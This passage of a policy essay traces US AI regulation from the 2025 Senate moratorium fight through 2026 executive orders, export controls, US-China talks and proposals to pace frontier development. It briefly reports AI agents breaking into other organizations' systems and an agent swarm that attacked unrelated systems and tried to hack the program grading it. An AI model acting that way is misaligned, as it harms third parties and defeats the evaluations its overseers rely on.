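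The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz voted for the amendment once he had lost, leaving Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only vote against it. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, agreed that just hours earlier the measure had seemed likely to survive. The contest had been close, since even if all 47 Democrats had joined the four Republican critics, they would have had only 51 votes.

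The moratorium probably failed because it covered too much. A law against deepfakes of children has almost no effect on competition with China, so senators could protect such laws without rejecting the argument that the United States must stay ahead. The broadband money gave rural states another reason to object. A moratorium limited to frontier models, closer to what OpenAI and Google had requested in March, would have avoided many of these complaints but would have been harder to fit into a budget bill.

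Supporters had a better argument about the cost of complying with many different laws. Altman told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could follow 50 sets of rules. Trump later said that under 50 sets of laws, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules", which Richards of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted with approval. If Trump is right, companies mostly have to follow one strict law, and the cost depends on what that law requires. Both versions of the argument apply equally well to an industry with no Chinese competitors.

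### Campaign money on both sides

The companies that wanted preemption also paid for public campaigns. During the fight over the moratorium, Doug Kelly, chief executive of the Meta-funded American Edge Project, told The Texas Tribune that the country was "in a race with China" and that a "state-by-state system will only slow us down". The group's Facebook and television advertisements urged Americans to protect their "competitive edge". When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI rules, Kelly said that Chinese propaganda was trying to stop Americans from building data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it".

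OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz founded Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked New York's RAISE Act, in August 2025, the month after the Senate vote. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that the group raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one of them for California.

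Opponents of the moratorium also campaigned, and some tried to reach the same conservative audience. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax that would remind viewers of conservatives' past warnings about AI "going rogue", including some by Cruz. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied Congress for states' rights and consumer protection.

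This spending suggests that commercial interest motivated both the talk of China and the pressure for weak rules, since Meta and Andreessen Horowitz would want to avoid state laws whatever China did. They presumably raised China because they expected the argument to persuade people, and it may have persuaded some. But the moratorium failed despite both the argument and the lobbying.

### The December 2025 executive order

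House Republican leaders tried again in the autumn and met resistance from their own members, so Trump acted alone. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order against state AI laws. He said "There's only going to be one winner here" and named the United States and China as the likely candidates, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). According to the order, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" in order to win, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025).

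The order creates a task force under the attorney general to challenge state laws in court and has the Commerce Department list "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list can lose federal broadband money and other grants. Reviewers must also look for state laws that impose ideological bias on models or make them alter truthful answers, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. That concern came from American domestic politics and had little to do with China. The White House had evidently learned from the defeat in July which laws to avoid. NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* reported that Sacks said the administration would go after only "the most onerous and excessive" laws and would leave alone measures such as those on children's safety.

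Trump's main argument was that Chinese companies have one place to go for approval, while American ones might need "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). This describes the state laws on frontier models poorly, since neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires anyone's approval to release a model. The comparison with China also supports having a single national regulator with the power to refuse approval, which would be stricter than anything in California. Trump seemed to accept this when he said "you can have disapproval too, but it's one source", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*, but his executive order sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

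Trump also said that the United States was "winning by a lot", which weakens the case for haste.

The order followed months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Bloomberg Government noted that executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang had warned that state laws could make the country less competitive with China. Populist Republicans took two alternative drafts to the White House in the final week but failed to change the result. The industry succeeded in December after failing in July largely because it needed to convince one president instead of a majority of the Senate. Opponents of SB 1047 had similarly needed to convince only Newsom.

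An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, as OpenAI had acknowledged in its March footnote. The administration has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and states can challenge conditions that Congress never attached to their grants. In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) expected these legal hurdles to leave the order's full impact uncertain. The order may still have discouraged some legislators from passing new laws, though that effect would be difficult to detect.

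### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, two days after news of Trump's order on voluntary government reviews of frontier models, three House Republicans and three House Democrats released a proposal that combined preemption with new federal duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the group. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI.

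| | Senate moratorium, June 2025 | Executive order, December 2025 | House draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Condition on federal funds | Lawsuits and conditions on federal funds | Federal law |
| Duration | 10 years, or 5 in the compromise | No fixed end | 3 years |
| State laws affected | Most laws aimed at AI | Laws the administration considers onerous | Laws on developing models |
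| Federal duties in return | None | None | Safety frameworks, audits and whistleblower protection |
| Outcome | Removed, 99 to 1 | Signed | Released for comment |

The draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights, respond to safety incidents and manage the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The revenue threshold and the definition of a catastrophe closely follow SB 53. The penalties are much higher than SB 53's, at up to $1 million a day, and the draft adds auditing standards, which SB 53 lacks.

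Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. But the bill would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Rivalry was a smaller part of the case for this proposal. In the statements that Roll Call quoted, Obernolte wanted the United States to continue "to lead the world in AI", and Trahan wanted to protect national security "without smothering American innovation", but neither mentioned China. They used the language of leadership to promote a bill that would impose more duties on developers than any previous federal law. This is more evidence that such language does not always lead to weak rules.

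Safety groups opposed the draft anyway. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to reject a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little in exchange for preemption.

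Their objection depends partly on how courts would separate development from use. If a state required chatbots to refuse to discuss methods of suicide with children, the law would concern use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply and could then argue that the state was regulating development. AI can also change a lot in three years. On the other hand, a federal law would cover developers in all 50 states, and most states have no frontier safety law for it to displace.

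The sponsors published the text as a discussion draft to gather comments before formally introducing a bill, so every state law remained in force. Releasing a draft requires no votes, so the bipartisan launch showed only that a compromise between preemption and safety duties could attract members of both parties.

### Chip sales to China

The administration's chip policy is one test of how seriously it took the race. In the Action Plan, it described denying advanced computing power to adversaries as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Yet that same month it decided to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip to China, after restricting those sales in April. Anthropic objected that the reversal could undermine American dominance in AI, according to Blockchain News' *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Bolster US Leadership*. On December 8, Trump announced that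 Nvidia could also sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the U.S. government taking a quarter of the revenue. Three days later he signed the order against state laws and said there would be only one winner.

Critics see the administration's willingness to sell chips to China as a sign that the race argument was a pretext. Someone who believed that a few months of delay could hand victory to China should be reluctant to sell it the equipment it most needs. Meyer reported that DeepSeek had admitted access to chips was its biggest bottleneck. Transformer says the administration kept Biden's talk of a race while "repurposing" it to justify a sharp change of policy, and points to the officials' ties to the industry. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and Palantir. Nvidia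 gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

Sacks has a coherent reply, which is that the United States wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He argues that if American companies refuse to sell chips to China, Chinese companies will learn to make their own and eventually sell them to everyone else, so it is better to keep Chinese AI dependent on American hardware. This makes more sense if no one is about to build artificial general intelligence, because there is then less reason to stop a rival from building it first. Krishnan called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". Huang has an obvious interest in Sacks's argument because Nvidia sells the chips, though the argument could still be correct.

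Sacks's defence of chip sales weakens the case against safety rules for frontier models. If the race is a decades-long contest for customers, a month's lead in model capability matters much less than in a sprint, and a rule that delays a release by two weeks does little harm. But if a month's lead matters a great deal, selling advanced chips to China is dangerous. An official can consistently favour both chip sales and light rules, but needs a reason for the light rules other than the fear that China will reach the frontier first.

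Competition for customers gives some reason to remove state laws that make AI harder to sell or use, such as rules on AI in hiring. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would leave those laws in place but override state laws on AI development. The December order could affect both.

Commercial interest and a general dislike of regulation explain the administration's choices more simply than fear that China would overtake the United States. Nvidia gained from the chip sales, AI developers and their investors stood to gain from preemption, and the administration was cutting rules for other industries at the same time. Some officials may also have sincerely believed in Sacks's version of the race. But fear of being overtaken fits only the effort to preempt state AI laws, not the chip sales, and the administration would have had ample reason to oppose those laws without it.

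## The 2026 executive order on testing frontier models

In the spring of 2026, alarm about an American model led the Trump administration to reconsider government testing. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, so they could repair their software before anyone used similar abilities against them. OpenAI soon gave a select group a preview of a model with similar abilities, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

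Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that by early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, which would be much stricter. Another plan would have made the Pentagon test any model used by federal, state or local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

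Rivalry with China was at most a secondary reason for these plans. Officials knew that Chinese developers were trying to catch up and might soon have models like Mythos, but their first concern was the safety of American banks, which criminals would threaten even if China had no AI industry. The White House would probably have drafted some kind of order without the rivalry.

### The cancelled signing

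The White House reportedly showed companies a draft of the order late on Tuesday, May 19. On Wednesday it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign it the next afternoon. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

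Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He also talked about the jobs AI was creating and added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

Twelve days later, on June 2, he signed a revised version. The draft had leaked in the meantime, and Gizmodo printed it in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The Federal Register published the signed order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

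| | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a model goes to other "trusted partners" | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold | No change |
| Who decides that a model is covered | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | No change |
| Licensing | No authority for any mandatory licence or clearance | No change |
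| Time for agencies to design the framework | 60 days | 60 days |
| Action if a model proves dangerous | None specified | None specified |

The review period is the only important difference between the two versions. Both mostly concern the government's own computer systems and a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would find and fix software flaws.

Some reports make the revision sound larger. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* described the cancelled version as having "stricter requirements". It also quoted a source who credited David Sacks with three concessions: the 30-day limit, voluntary participation and a restriction to advanced models. The leaked draft already contained the last two, so Sacks may have won them earlier, or the source may have given him too much credit. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the version shown to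 companies on May 19 asked for models "at least 90 days" before release, which would make 90 days a minimum instead of a maximum. Someone may have softened the wording before the draft leaked, or SiliconANGLE may have misread it.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days end when a developer shares its model with trusted partners, not when it releases the model to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a participating developer might wait much longer than a month for a public launch.

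Just Security argues that even without the clause against licensing, the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system, because Trump cited no statute that would allow one and the courts would have stopped him. The clause mattered more as a political signal, since it rejected Hassett's idea in writing. The version Trump refused to sign on May 21 contained the same clause, so he cannot have refused because it lacked a promise not to license.

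### Why Trump changed his mind

Trump's remark about the lead is more direct evidence than anything in the case of California's SB 1047, where Governor Newsom's veto message did not mention China. Trump made the decision himself and, on the same day, gave rivalry as his reason for stopping a particular document. However, he lost nothing by giving that reason, and he had used it for other policies before.

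The argument seems to have reached Trump through Sacks, who by then was advising the White House from outside. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He then called Trump on Wednesday night or Thursday morning, depending on the account. He reportedly told the president that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a later administration might make the review compulsory. Only the second objection depends on China, although Fortune reports that Sacks considers the race with China potentially existential, a view that is hard to reconcile with his defence of chip sales to China.

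Other technology executives, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, also opposed the order, according to SiliconANGLE, which cited Politico. OpenAI reportedly supported it. Commercial interest can therefore lead a company to oppose or support a review. A review delays every participant's sales, but it also gives the companies closest to the government a say in who gets early access to the best models, and OpenAI could expect to be one of those companies.

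Several people told Nextgov that some chief executives could not attend the ceremony. This might explain why Trump postponed it, but not why the review period was two thirds shorter in the order he later signed.

The administration was also divided, and Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed. Outside the government, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had asked the president to make testing mandatory. One person quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein explained the cancellation more simply, saying that Trump "just hates regulation". That would not by itself explain why he did not also reject the June version, which Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described as nearly identical to the leaked draft.

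Trump had also met Xi Jinping in China the week before, accompanied by American technology executives. The trip may have made him think more about competition with China, but the White House circulated the draft and sent the invitations after he came back, so Sacks's call fits the timing much better. Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, mention the summit only as an example of how Trump promotes the industry's leaders. Trump also did not suggest that he had seen anything alarming in China, since his point was that the United States was ahead.

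The revision supports the race argument as a cause. It shortened the delay, and someone who fears losing a lead should object mainly to delay. If the American lead is six to nine months, a 90-day hold could use up a third to a half of it, and a 30-day hold a ninth to a sixth. But a company that simply wanted to sell its model sooner would have asked for the same change. According to press reports cited by Just Security, the shorter period was critical to overcoming the industry's scepticism.

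Frazier and Rozenshtein, who thought the order worth signing, accept that 90 days is a real drawback when models improve so quickly. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that developers had recently released six models within three months. The government's testers at CAISI might have struggled to review that many at once. Shortening the period was therefore reasonable, whatever Trump's motive.

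The order arose from one national-security concern, the danger of AI-assisted hacking, but another, the fear of losing the lead in AI, probably helped to delay it by 12 days and shorten the review. This is the clearest sign so far of rivalry weakening an American AI rule, but the effect was small because the rule was voluntary in both versions, and developers could have declined a 90-day review.

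### Stricter limits within weeks

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Mythos 5 and its newly released public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, and as a result the public lost access altogether. Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with Bessent beforehand, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

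The administration next asked OpenAI not to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, so on June 26 the company launched it to only about 20 partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On the same day the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable 5 blocked without explanation. OpenAI received permission for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

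OpenAI therefore waited 12 days for permission, less than half the 30 days in the order and a small part of the American lead. The wait is a rare direct measurement of how long government review delays a frontier model, though one case under improvised rules may not predict the next.

Some people made the race argument against these restrictions. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, warned that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Saif Khan, who had advised the Commerce Department under Biden, called them "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". If fear of losing the lead had governed its policy, the administration should have objected to these restrictions far more than to a voluntary review, but it imposed them itself.

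One possible explanation is that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic had wanted to rule out its use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, takes this possibility seriously but concedes that another administration might legitimately have done the same. Hostility toward Anthropic cannot explain the limits on OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Pentagon.

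A more likely explanation is that officials give more weight to a specific danger than to a general worry about speed. Losing the lead over China was an abstract risk, whereas Bessent had a warning from the head of a large company about a model that was already public. The restrictions also fit the rivalry with China because export controls are aimed at foreigners. An official who worries about China can support them as a defence of American technology, even if American customers lose the product too.

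Khan blamed the harshness of the response on the administration's earlier neglect of AI risks, which had left it without preparation or experts. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that a government without a settled process would respond to a threat in a panic. But cancelling the May ceremony cannot have made much difference, because agencies had 60 days to write the framework. Even if Trump had signed the order on May 21, they could have finished as late as July 20, more than five weeks after the export controls.

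By late June, some executives were telling Politico that the improvised system was worse for them than anything Biden had proposed. Paul Lekas of SIIA, one of the trade groups that had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, now saw "a real need for a formal process". His members wanted to know in advance what the government would allow, not to take on more safety duties. A clear rule that causes a month's delay can hurt a company less than an unclear rule whose effects it can't predict.

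### A framework kept private

Agencies carried out some of the order quickly. On July 14, 12 days after the order's deadline, the White House announced the clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security run it with companies that volunteer, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

The framework for reviewing models was ready by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. White House staff went over the final version with companies on August 4, and those present agreed to it. The administration then declined to publish it. The order required secrecy only for the tests of hacking ability, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are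 going to broadcast them to everyone".

As a result, outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or how companies become trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody would say whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. Companies that were not at the meeting, including smaller laboratories, also lacked information about the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Vice President Vance had warned in Paris about this kind of advantage for established companies. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown.

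Keeping the threshold secret has a plausible security justification, because a developer or foreign government could use a published threshold to train a model that falls just below it. That would not justify withholding the rules on confidentiality or the criteria for choosing partners. Secrecy also means the public cannot tell whether a review has found anything. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

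### Oversight or deregulation

CSIS saw the order as a continuation of light regulation and wrote that "accelerationists still rule the roost". It noted that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order mostly extended existing practice to more agencies. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico, which called the shorter review the industry's "latest victory".

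Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) considered the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight. In September, Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) described a "more cautious, custodial stance". The Center for American Progress went furthest, arguing that the order, the export controls and the supervised launch of GPT-5.6 together amounted to licensing, and that the program was voluntary "in name only". A company that has seen the government take a competitor's product off the market will think carefully before declining a request.

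Politicians and analysts disagreed in the same way. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, complained of the "fiction of 'voluntarism'", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both could be right, because an order can give officials more power over companies without protecting the public better.

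Much of the disagreement arises because the writers were judging different things at different times. CSIS judged the text of the order, which is mild. The Center for American Progress wrote after the framework was finished and judged what officials had done since June. Just Security argues that the order was neither a turn towards regulation nor a retreat from it, because the administration governs by controlling access to valuable things and rewarding its allies. The events of June support this view, since officials limited Anthropic and OpenAI through decisions about those particular companies rather than under a general rule.

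Distinguishing security controls from developer duties resolves more of the dispute. The order dealt with hacking, gave the central decision to an intelligence agency and required nothing of developers. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) observed that AI safety was not its centrepiece. The order did not cover biological weapons, loss of control or harm to consumers, and it gave nobody a right to information or compensation. Security controls became much stronger in the summer of 2026, while federal duties to the public barely changed.

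Federal officials took up wider safety concerns only in late September, after AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems in several cases. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, submit to independent audits and have a board committee review their controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the agreement had no means of enforcement and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). SB 1047 would have required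 yearly audits from 2026.

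## US-China talks and domestic AI rules in late 2026

If rivalry with China keeps American AI rules weak, better relations should make stronger rules easier to pass. The second half of 2026 is a first, short test of this prediction. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September and again in Shenzhen in November. In the same months, AI company employees, chief executives and members of Congress proposed limits on frontier development that went well beyond California's SB 53.

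### The written agreement of September

During Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The first talks under Trump were due shortly before Xi's September visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on a channel for AI incidents during the preparatory meetings (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). American officials announced the plan before the leaders met, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

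The written commitments followed and are only a few sentences long. In a fact sheet late on September 25, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published nearly the same text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The Chinese version uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI", Trump's preferred term, although the White House said both sides had agreed to use "SI".

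Because the two texts match, this is the firmest AI commitment the governments made in these months, but it lacks detail. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

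### What officials said about Shenzhen

Most of the AI news from the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 came from officials' accounts. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, though without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries.

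Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first promise would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an operation. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement from either side, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

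The US-China talks did not concern rules for AI companies. On the day he met Xi, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

### Warmer relations and tighter chip controls

Relations between the two governments improved. In September they agreed to treat $30 billion of goods in each direction more favourably (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*). Xi said during the September visit that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties*). In Shenzhen, Xi and Trump held hands and briefly hugged, but they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in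 Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Competition in AI did not ease. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators had predicted in the summer that Washington would tighten its controls despite the talks. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new chip limits among the main threats to the détente.

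Fierce rivals can still have an incident channel, since countries that trust each other need one less. Some observers compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Each government would learn about the other's accidents but not its progress, so the channel would do little to deter cheating on an agreement to slow down.

The two governments therefore gained a way to manage their rivalry without reducing it much. That weakens the test, because such a slight thaw should have had little effect on American rules even if rivalry is a major reason they are weak. It also means the sudden interest in stronger rules probably had other causes.

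### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, two months before the September summit, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). More than 1,200 people had later signed it. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They were concerned about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

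The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, described it as preparation for future coordination. The signatories answered the objection about China by accepting its main premise, that no company or country can slow frontier AI development alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the laboratories' position in similar terms.

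This answer protects the letter from the race argument but makes the request easy to postpone, because every signatory's employer can keep going at full speed until other countries cooperate. By early December, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks but had not announced any joint work on tools for pacing.

### Amodei's plan

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as banks admit resident supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first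 step without waiting for competitors.

Amodei, who had opposed an American pause in 2023, gave two reasons for changing his position, neither of which involved better relations with China. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

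Amodei also thought extra time had become more useful. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, he wrote, so slowing down then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In terms of the condition for light rules, he had raised his estimate of Δp, the amount by which caution cuts the probability of an accident.

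In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and broader pacing of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself, and the proposed law would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. The 2025 campaign against state laws had the opposite aim.

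In response to the objection about China, Amodei rejects a general pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants the United States to maintain its restrictions on chip exports while it negotiates with Beijing. He also praised the new incident channel. In September he argued that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing.

Whether he is right depends on how well the export controls work. If the American lead is six to nine months and China does not slow down, one wait of 60 to 90 days could use up between a fifth and a half of it, and later waits would add to the loss. A ban on using a model for internal research also differs from a delay in releasing it, because if the company can still sell the model, Chinese developers can distill it while its American successor is delayed. Chip limits would have to make up for this.

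By early December the plan was still an outline with no bill text. It goes much further than what the Trump administration has accepted. In May, Trump declined to sign an order that would have let companies volunteer their models for reviews of up to 90 days.

### The ban bill and OpenAI's proposed limits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A November article in the libertarian magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists.

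The race argument is strongest against this bill, because the bill would stop work instead of attaching conditions to it. Sanders has also called for international cooperation, but an American law cannot stop Chinese laboratories, and neither summit produced a commitment that would do so. The bill had not become law by early December and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's speed limit addresses a similar danger, but with a waiting period instead of a ban.

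On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. The Next Web reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

The proposed agreement is among laboratories, so it would bind a Chinese developer only if that developer joined. Perplexity is useful here because anyone can measure it on a model with public weights, and many Chinese models have them. But a laboratory could still keep a stronger model to itself. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. By then, four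 days after the proposal, the laboratories had not agreed on a limit or how to measure it.

### Regulatory capture and self-policing

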